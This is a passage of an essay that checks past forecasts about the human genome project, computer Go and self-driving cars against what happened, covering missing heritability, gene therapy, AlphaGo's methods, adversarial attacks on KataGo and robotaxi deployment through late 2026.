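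Small effects are also hard to detect. By the usual statistical standard, a study has an even chance of finding a variant if its number of participants is roughly 30 divided by the share of variation the variant explains. The larger effect therefore requires about 16,000 people and the smaller one 250,000. The studies of 2009, with tens of thousands of people, could find only the largest effects.

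Yang and colleagues (2010) tested this explanation without identifying any single variant. They checked whether, among 3,925 unrelated people, those with slightly more similar DNA were also closer in height. Common variants accounted for about 45% of the variation in height, so much of the missing heritability came from variants whose effects were too small to detect individually.

Finding the individual variants took a much larger study. Yengo and colleagues (2022) combined data on 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 variants, which together explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. For people of other ancestries the figure was only 10 to 20%, largely because most participants were European.

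Whole-genome sequencing captures rare variants that the earlier tests missed. In 2022 Wainschtein and colleagues estimated from the full genomes of about 25,000 people that genetic variants explain 68% of the variation in height, though with a wide margin of error. A larger study in 2025, of almost 350,000 people in the UK Biobank, covered 34 traits and diseases and accounted for an average of about 88% of the heritability that researchers infer from the resemblance between relatives. Researchers have now accounted for most of the missing heritability, at least for height. Part of the old gap may never have existed, because twin studies can overestimate heritability.

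But accounting for variation achieves less than explaining it. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so an association usually points to a stretch of DNA rather than the base responsible. Most of these stretches lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. In 2007 researchers linked obesity to variants inside a gene called *FTO*, and many assumed that this gene was the cause. Eight years later, experiments suggested that the variants act on two other genes some distance away.

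### Why are there so many small effects?

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed an answer, the omnigenic model. They suppose that each trait has a modest number of core genes that affect it directly. For height, these might include genes that control bone growth. But the genes active in a cell influence one another through dense networks, so a change in almost any of them slightly alters what the core genes do. Each of the thousands of peripheral genes has a tiny effect, but together they account for most of the heritability.

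If the omnigenic model is right, finding more variants will not produce a short explanation of a trait, because most of them reveal little about its biology. Other geneticists object that nobody has a clear way to tell core genes from peripheral ones, and that many diseases may have no core genes. The height data give the model mixed support. Thousands of variants affect height, as the model predicts, but Yengo and colleagues found them clustered in about a fifth of the genome, often near genes that cause disorders of skeletal growth.

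Lewontin did not predict the tiny effects or the networks. But he was right that the same genetic change can have different consequences in different contexts, and that knowing a sequence would seldom be enough to give a causal explanation.

### The promised cures

At the announcement of the draft genome in June 2000, Collins told reporters to expect a complete transformation of medical treatment in perhaps 15 or 20 years. The following year, he and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that there would be predictive tests for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010. By 2020, they expected gene-based "designer drugs" to be on sale for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and doctors to choose cancer treatments using the genetic profile of the tumour. Collins was more guarded in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, where he warned that medical breakthroughs would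 always come more slowly than people wished.

The tests were on sale by 2010, but they were of little use. Paynter and colleagues combined 101 variants linked to heart disease into a score and checked it against 12 years of records for about 19,000 women. Once they took ordinary risk factors into account, the score did not improve the predictions, though asking about family history did. Collins himself wrote that year that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people.

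The forecasts for 2020 were more accurate in some areas of medicine than others. Doctors now routinely choose drugs for several cancers based on the tumour's mutations. The new treatments for diabetes and obesity came mainly from research on gut hormones rather than from the genome, and psychiatric drugs changed little. Genetics produced one clear success against heart disease. In 2003 researchers linked very high cholesterol in some families to a gene called *PCSK9*, and others soon found that people with broken copies had unusually few heart attacks. Drugs that block the gene's protein went on sale in 2015.

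Kurzweil's medical forecasts did worse than his account of sequencing. In 2007 he expected drugs within five to ten years that would block the insulin receptor in fat cells, letting people eat as much as they liked and stay slim, but none arrived. He also praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug that had done well in mid-stage trials, but Pfizer had stopped developing it in 2006 after too many patients in the final trial died.

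By 2011 the leaders of the field had revised their timelines. Green and Guyer of NHGRI published a roadmap predicting that most improvements in the effectiveness of health care would come after 2020. They expected research until then to focus mainly on understanding the biology of genomes and disease.

### Gene therapy's long detour

Gene therapy seemed to offer a way to treat a disease without fully explaining it. If a patient has a broken gene, doctors can supply a working copy without knowing every detail of what went wrong. In 1990 doctors gave the first gene therapy to a girl with an immune disorder. Even Lewontin thought it seemed to have worked, though the girl also kept taking a conventional drug.

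The obstacle turned out to be delivering the new gene into cells, which doctors usually do with a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died four days after receiving such a virus in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, because his immune system reacted violently to it. In trials in Paris and London that began around the same time, doctors restored the immune systems of most of the 20 children they treated, but five of the children later developed leukaemia after the virus inserted its DNA next to genes that control cell growth.

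Researchers spent years developing safer viruses. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. Doctors can now treat haemophilia by giving liver cells a working copy of the clotting gene. This avoids the difficulty Lewontin described, because it no longer matters which of the 208 changes a patient has. But sales have been poor, and Pfizer withdrew its haemophilia therapy in 2025 for lack of demand.

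Gene editing, which changes a cell's own DNA, reached patients faster. Britain and then the United States approved the first such treatment, Casgevy, in late 2023, about eleven years after scientists showed that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease, whose cause biologists had known since the 1950s. It weakens a gene called *BCL11A* and leaves the sickle cell mutation in place. *BCL11A* switches off fetal haemoglobin, the form babies make before birth, so weakening it lets the patient's blood cells make that form again. Researchers linked *BCL11A* to fetal haemoglobin through genome-wide association studies in 2007 and 2008, so the method that explained so little about height led to a treatment here.

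Some treatments are now designed for a single person. In 2018 doctors in Boston treated a girl with a fatal brain disease about a year after sequencing her genome, using a drug they had designed for her mutation. It seemed to reduce her seizures, but she died in 2021. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a gene editor to KJ Muldoon, a baby whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. They had designed and made it for him in six months. After treatment, he could eat more protein and take less medicine.

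### Why reading got so far ahead

Reading a genome means repeating one operation billions of times. Laboratories could divide the work among thousands of machines and measure the error rate the same day. Speeding up one step made every genome faster to read. Collins and colleagues credit much of the Human Genome Project's success to its explicit milestones.

Explanations of genetic variants do not build on one another in the same way. Knowing how a variant near *FTO* affects fat cells gives a researcher little help in working out how another variant affects the heart. Computers can now predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, but even a correct shape doesn't show how a change in the protein will affect a patient.

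Developing treatments is slower still, because researchers have to wait for trial patients to get better or worse. If finding the right gene takes two years of a 15-year drug project, making that step instant saves only 13% of the time. Cheap sequencing has helped more by improving the choice of drug targets. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs with genetic evidence behind them were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval, though most still failed.

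### Scoring the three targets

| Target | Forecast | Timing verdict | Reason verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Planners: done by 2005 | Right, and slightly cautious | Right: they planned for better machines |
| Reading | Early opponents: not in a reasonable time | Wrong | Real obstacle, but removed in time |
| Explaining | Collins, 2001: hereditary causes of common diseases "soon" | Too early | Missed how many small effects there were |
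| Explaining | Lewontin, 1992: sequence will not reveal causes | Mostly right so far | Partly right |
| Curing | Collins and McKusick, 2001: gene-based drugs for common diseases by 2020 | Too early, except for cancer | Underestimated biology and trials |
| Curing | Lewontin, 1992: no clear path from sequence to therapy | Right for about 20 years | Partly right, but missed delivery |
| Curing | Green and Guyer, 2011: most benefits after 2020 | Right so far | Right: biology had to come first |

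Lewontin gave no dates, so the verdicts on his timing are generous. He set his doubts against promises of results "just around the corner", and by that standard he did well. He did less well on cystic fibrosis, where he wrote that it was hard to know what to do next with the gene. The first drug to act on the faulty protein went on sale in 2012, and a combination approved in 2019 works for about 90% of patients. In his partial defence, chemists found the first drug by testing more than 200,000 compounds to see which ones helped, much as he said medicine had always made progress.

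## Why did Go fall sooner than the sceptics said?

The best-known errors about the board game Go came from people who expected a long wait, unlike those about genomics, which came from people who promised cures too soon. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics of AI said that Go was a better test of intelligence. Some predicted that no program would ever seriously challenge the best players, but a program beat one of them in 2016.

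### Why Go looked hard

A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, and a Go player has about 250. A program that checked every possibility 12 moves ahead would have to examine 35<sup>12</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, sequences in chess and 250<sup>12</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup>, in Go, which is about 18 billion times as many.

The program must also estimate who is ahead at the end of each sequence. In chess it can do this roughly by adding up the values of the pieces, such as one point for a pawn and three for a bishop. Deep Blue probably evaluated a single position no better than an average amateur, but it evaluated 200 million a second. In Go every stone is worth the same, and a stone counts only if the opponent can't eventually capture it. To work that out, a player may have to read many moves ahead in several parts of the board at once.

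Results on small boards suggest that judging positions was a bigger obstacle than the number of positions. Go on a 9-by-9 board has about 10<sup>38</sup> positions, far fewer than the 10<sup>45</sup> of chess. Yet *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) dates the first win without a handicap over a world-class player on that board to August 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. The number of positions can't explain that delay, though Go programmers had much smaller budgets than IBM, which explains some of it.

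### The forecasts

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. This described the programs fairly but didn't show how fast they were improving.

David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, told the same newspaper that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to play intelligently, as a person does. He still held a similar view in *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), saying that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would, but he gave no date for when one would arrive.

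Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, thought Go programmers were repeating an old mistake. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he forecast that engineers could build a champion-level machine within ten years, using the same brute force that had worked in chess.

Hsu proposed two ways to shrink the search. With alpha-beta pruning, a program abandons a move as soon as another is certain to be better, which reduces the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. With null-move pruning, the program checks whether a player would still be winning after skipping a turn, and if so stops examining that line. Together they reduce the number of choices to about its fourth root. The fourth root of Go's 250 choices is about 4, while the square root of chess's 35 is about 6, so a Go program with both methods would face a slower-growing search than a chess program with only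 alpha-beta pruning.

Judging positions was harder to speed up. Hsu estimated that a program might need to examine up to a million positions to decide whether one group of stones would survive. A typical game has more than ten such groups, and they can affect one another. He hoped that a program could store each answer and reuse it until something nearby changed. He thought a program that did this on hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue could beat anyone.

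In 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best, how long it would take a machine to beat a top professional without a head start. He said "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions.

### Choosing moves by playing at random

By then programmers had found a way to avoid judging positions at all. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, dates from 2006, when Coulom used it in Crazy Stone. A program repeats four steps as often as time allows:

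1. Starting from the current position, follow promising moves to a position at the edge of what the program has explored so far.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss for that position and for every position on the way to it.
4. Add a new position to the tree of explored moves.

The random games are terrible Go, but a player who is ahead tends to win more of them. If random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better. To make this comparison, the program needs only the rules and the result of each game.

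It also has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to explore the move with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of wins in *n* random games after that move, *N* is the number of games tried from the position in total, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose that one move has won 540 games out of 900 and another 50 out of 100, and that *c* is 1. The first scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 and the second 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76, so the program tries the second next, although it has won less often. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is a safer choice than one with 7 in 10.

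Programs improved quickly with this method. By 2014 they matched the best professionals on the small board, and on the full board Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a head start of four stones. But progress had slowed, and Schaeffer and colleagues rated the best programs as very strong amateurs. They expected programs to reach the top eventually by adding a little knowledge of the game to the random moves, and thought programs should avoid judging positions entirely.

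### Learning to judge a position

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, gave its program AlphaGo a way to judge positions. The researchers kept tree search but added two neural networks.

The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the next move correctly more than half the time. Copies of the network then played one another, and further training made the winning side's moves more probable. In a real game, the network narrows about 250 legal moves to a handful worth exploring.

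The researchers had AlphaGo play millions of games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from that position. The search could then stop after a few moves and average the network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game.

Monte Carlo tree search let programs get as far as strong amateur play without the judgement that the sceptics had said was missing. They reached the top only after they acquired that judgement through learning. DeepMind reported in Nature that AlphaGo was stronger than every other program even when it judged positions with its value network alone, without simulated games. Against Fan Hui, the European champion, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match with Kasparov.

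The obstacle was real, but programmers could get past it without understanding human judgement well enough to write it down. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake about the knowledge a translator needs. Fotland was also wrong to expect that a strong Go program would have to think like a person. In 1997 the reporter who interviewed Hut wrote that beating a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", but withdrew this in a 2016 article reprinted by the Deccan Herald. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo could not even play a similar game with different rules. DeepMind partly answered this objection in December 2017 with AlphaZero, a single method that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though each game needed a separately trained network.

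### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a March match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, whom Silver and Hassabis (*AlphaGo*, 2016) call the top player of the previous decade.

Many experts still expected Lee to win. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had helped write *Go-bot, go*, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without enough experience. Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1, winning only the fourth game, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Hut told the reporter that his own forecast had been "way off".

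Lee and Schaeffer had reasonable evidence, but it was five months old. They judged the program by its games against Fan, which were well below Lee's standard. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee about 600 Elo points above the version that played Fan, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 97% of the time.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. In October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke.

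### How surprising was it?

In Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said he had expected a win like AlphaGo's over Fan Hui to take another five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said experts in general had expected a similar wait, according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*. But Hassabis had an interest in making the result look early, and nobody seems to have surveyed the experts beforehand.

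The past progress of Go programs was a better guide than the sceptics' forecasts. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the usual unit of a head start, so a program that improves by one stone needs one stone less to beat the same opponent. In 2014 the program Crazy Stone needed a four-stone head start to beat a top professional, and at one stone a year it would have caught up in about 2018. AlphaGo was about two years ahead of that trend. The estimate is rough because progress was uneven. In one series of contests, the head start that programs needed fell by four stones in a single year, and in another stretch it did not fall for three years.

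Grace also found that faster computers could account for about half of the improvement. Doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, enough to beat the same program without the extra power about 65% of the time, though each further doubling added less.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), written just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that AlphaGo's jump was smaller than it looked. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had used. The smallest version DeepMind tested was only slightly stronger than the rival program Crazy Stone, and the gap between the smallest and largest versions was roughly the gap between a good amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people wrote most of the rival programs. Facebook's program,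 which also used neural networks, had gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months.

Brundage also thought that people were quoting the most pessimistic experts. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, had told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in ratings and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which was about one year too early. But progress slowed after 2011, so the same calculation in 2014 would have given a later date. Coulom's guess of ten years was therefore less careless than it now seems.

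Later versions of AlphaGo weaken the argument about hardware. AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, yet it won all 100 games against the version that had used many machines to beat Lee, because its designers had found better methods. But training it took enormous computing power, and AI Impacts put the cost at roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculates that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Brundage was right that a forecaster should have asked what would happen if a rich company took up the problem, since a trend set by hobbyists and small university groups could not show the effect of that investment.

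### Chess took forty years

Herbert Simon made the opposite error about chess. In 1957 he forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Many early programmers wanted machines to examine only the moves a thoughtful person would consider. They made little progress, because people choose those moves by recognising patterns, and nobody could program that.

In the late 1970s, the success of a program called Chess 4.x showed that examining every move worked better than examining only the promising ones. Faster computers then played better, because each extra move of lookahead added 200 to 300 rating points. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, recalls that this regularity first persuaded him that a machine could beat the champion. Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead in every line, and much further in selected ones.

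Forecasting computer chess became easier once programs improved steadily. The best program was rated about 2,000 in 1980, and the world champion about 2,900. At 50 points a year, the average Grace found over four decades, programs would have caught up in 1998. David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy writes that he later published a forecast that a program would first beat a reigning champion in 1997. The date was correct, though Levy is recounting his own successes.

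| Forecaster | Forecast | Timing verdict | Reason verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Chess champion by 1967 | Too early by 30 years | Wrong: exhaustive calculation won, not humanlike selection |
| Hut, 1997 | Go in perhaps 100 years or more | Too late by about 80 years | Weak: judged only by the programs of the day |
| Fotland, 1997 | Go needs intelligent play, not brute force | No date | Partly right: judgement mattered, but not humanlike thought |
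| Hsu, 2007 | Go champion by 2017, by brute force | Right | Wrong: learning did most of the work |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Programs overtake people in 2015 | Too early by a year | None: extended a trend |
| Coulom, 2014 | Top professional beaten in about 2024 | Too late by 8 years | Named no obstacle with the date |
| Schaeffer, 2016 | Lee beats AlphaGo | Wrong | Judged an older version |

Hsu predicted the date more accurately than anyone else who explained how a machine would win at Go, but his explanation was wrong. He correctly expected computers to become fast enough, but engineers used most of the extra speed to train networks rather than to search more positions. Levy and Yamashita both predicted the date to within about a year. Two successes are too few to show that extrapolating trends is reliable, and trends that misled forecasters are easier to forget, but both men did better than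 those who reasoned only from how hard the game seemed.

### Beating a superhuman program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that superhuman Go programs have a serious weakness. They trained a program to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any person. The attacking program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it.

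In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, though a competent human player would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading programs.

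Hut's forecast was still wrong despite these attacks, since AlphaGo had already beaten champions in matches. But the attacks show that the networks had not fully learned how to judge which stones will survive. They judge ordinary positions better than any person, but probably learned little about large rings because these rarely appear in normal games.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, which KataGo's developers had done; repeated rounds of training against new attackers; and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three most of the time, and won about 90% of games against the developers' version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples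 of the trap without learning to recognise it in general.

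## Why did self-driving cars arrive late?

Rare situations are a bigger problem for a self-driving car than for a Go program, because far more can happen on a street than on a board and a single mistake can kill someone. Sceptics and promoters both misjudged this problem, at different times.

### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Levy and Murnane argued that computers do well at tasks whose rules someone can state, such as approving mortgages. They put driving a truck through traffic at the opposite extreme, because a driver reacts to a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. Their best-known example, which Frey and Osborne quote in *The Future of Employment*, was a left turn against oncoming traffic, for which "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that drivers follow. They gave no date for when this might change, and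 they expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep moving.

At first, events seemed to support them. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entry travelled less than eight miles. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 six finished a course of about 60 miles in a mock town, obeying California's traffic laws among cars with human drivers. The qualifying rounds included left turns across oncoming traffic. The vehicles made these turns largely by following rules, using lasers to measure the distance and speed of each approaching car and pulling out if the gap was long enough.

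In October 2010, Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, praised Levy and Murnane's research but wrote that within a few years technology had begun to overturn their conclusion.

Levy and Murnane chose a poor example in the left turn, since a fairly simple rule could handle most such turns. But their broader point was that driving involves too many factors for anyone to write down, and a mock town could not test that.

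### What the companies promised

Companies went on to promise cars that would drive themselves almost anywhere, usually by about 2020.

| Forecaster | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Three years late, and then only near Phoenix |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Missed |
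| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Taxis with no steering wheel, in large numbers | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | Missed; GM closed its Cruise division in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; Tesla began with about 30 in 2025 |

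Outsiders were no more cautious. According to The New York Review of Books, Morgan Stanley analysts predicted in 2013 that fully self-driving cars would arrive between 2018 and 2022 and make up the whole market by 2026.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews twenty forecasts by executives that he had collected by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none has come true, even late. Brooks chose the list to illustrate hype, so it can't be used to estimate how often executives are wrong in general. But these were large companies describing their own products, and the forecasts that failed were all too optimistic.

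### Brooks's own predictions

Most of the predictions that Brooks published in January 2018 took the form "not before" a given year. Many readers thought them very pessimistic.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Held, if Phoenix's suburbs don't count |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Held |
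| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere a passenger wants, within part of a major city | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Held, but far too optimistic |

A "not before" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date, so Brooks could have got most of these right by choosing later dates. His predictions still did much better than the promoters', because the dates the promoters had committed to passed without the technology arriving.

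Brooks's clearest mistake was to predict that taxis that pick people up and drop them off where they like would not exist before 2032. He concedes that by 2024 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this. But he doesn't count his prediction as simply wrong, because the cars call on remote staff when they get stuck and don't always stop where he asks. Brooks writes that people believe the cars need help every few miles. California's regulator has since published figures that suggest they need it less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The figure may leave out help that a car receives while moving, but a taxi that needs advice once in about 25 rides is close to what Brooks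 had ruled out.

He has also been too cautious about the past year. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good shot at expanding from five cities to ten, and it had passed ten by September. He wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic use of a taxi without a steering wheel, but Tesla started such a service with its Cybercab about nine months later. The service is small, so he could still argue that it is not realistic.

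### The long tail in numbers

Suppose an experimental car handles ordinary driving perfectly but fails in certain unusual situations. A hundred of these each come up once every 10,000 miles, another hundred once every 100,000 miles, another hundred once every million miles, and so on. The engineers deal with the most frequent ones first.

| Situations solved | Average distance between failures | How often each situation in the next hundred comes up |
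|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 miles | Every 10,000 miles |
| 100 | 900 miles | Every 100,000 miles |
| 200 | 9,000 miles | Every million miles |
| 300 | 90,000 miles | Every 10 million miles |
| 400 | 900,000 miles | Every 100 million miles |

Every hundred situations the engineers solve makes failures ten times rarer. If every situation takes the same effort, going from 90,000 miles between failures to 900,000 takes as much work as going from 90 to 900. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision team until 2022, calls this the march of nines, because each step adds another nine to the car's reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%). At each step, the engineers also have to drive ten times as far to come across the next hundred situations. Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy was the same mistake about translation, of assuming that a system that usually works is almost finished.

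Early demonstrations therefore gave little idea of how much work remained. In this example, a car that failed every 90 miles would have about an even chance of finishing DARPA's 60-mile course without a failure. After the engineers had solved 200 situations, it would fail every 9,000 miles, less than a year's driving for a typical American. By comparison, Americans have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles.

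One improvement can solve many driving situations at once if the software learns something general, but some situations are still very odd. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, because the software misjudged which way the pickup would go. A few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so they all share a flaw until it is fixed, which a single update can do.

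### How many miles would prove it?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than *F*, the cars must go so far without a death that cars with rate *F* would manage it only 5% of the time. This gives

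*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

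Self-driving cars arrived late because rare situations on the road were hard to handle. Kalra and Paddock correctly calculated that test driving could not prove the cars safe before they were sold, but that does not explain the delay, because the companies did not wait for proof. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in October 2020, after roughly 20 million miles of road testing.

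### What finally worked

Waymo opened its service before its cars could drive everywhere. It mapped part of one city in detail, tested there, launched and then expanded outward. A car that stays on those streets has fewer situations to handle, and its map already shows the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. This partly avoided the long tail of rare situations, and Waymo still expands this way. In late October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles in and around five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

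The cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The sensors fail in different conditions. Glare can blind a camera without affecting radar, and lidar works in the dark.

Engineers train neural networks on recorded driving to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do next, so nobody had to discover the full set of rules that Levy and Murnane thought a computer would need. Engineers also replay recorded events in simulation, changing a cyclist's speed or when a pedestrian steps out, so one strange encounter can become thousands of practice runs. Waymo's cars have driven billions of simulated miles.

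With remote assistance, a car in an odd situation only has to recognize that it is odd, stop safely and request help from a person. But sometimes a car fails to recognize the problem. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as is sensible after most collisions, while she was trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, closed the taxi business a year later.

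Remote help can also run out when an event that is rare for any one car affects hundreds at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that cars sat waiting and blocked junctions. Brooks suspects that Waymo did not have enough staff on duty.

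### Driving with cameras alone

Tesla chose to rely on cameras and neural networks, without lidar or detailed maps of each city. People drive mainly by sight, cameras are cheap, and millions of customers' cars can supply examples of rare situations. If the approach works, Tesla can offer self-driving almost anywhere. Critics reply that cameras have to infer distance, and that a car with only one type of sensor has no backup when that sensor is wrong.

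Tesla's system can now drive in far more places than Waymo's, but in customers' cars a person still has to watch the road. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that federal filings list three more fatal crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems reportedly switched on, though the filings are heavily redacted and leave out much of what happened. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026 and finds that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Motorhead is a critic of Tesla, and we can't tell from the count how the software would do alone, because a driver shares responsibility in each case.

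Tesla's driverless taxis give a more direct comparison, but they have not driven far. In July the company reported that they had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and had no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Average American drivers, who have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, would have roughly a 75% chance of going that far without a reported injury. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven. Nobody has yet shown whether cameras alone can be enough for a large driverless service.

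### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's cars reached one million miles with no one at the wheel in early 2023. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compared crashes over 7.1 million of these miles with those of human drivers. By June 2026 the total was about 271 million miles, having doubled roughly every six months.

In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the new total at 14 cities, and *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo usually starts a new city with a waiting list, but on 14 October it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a ride.

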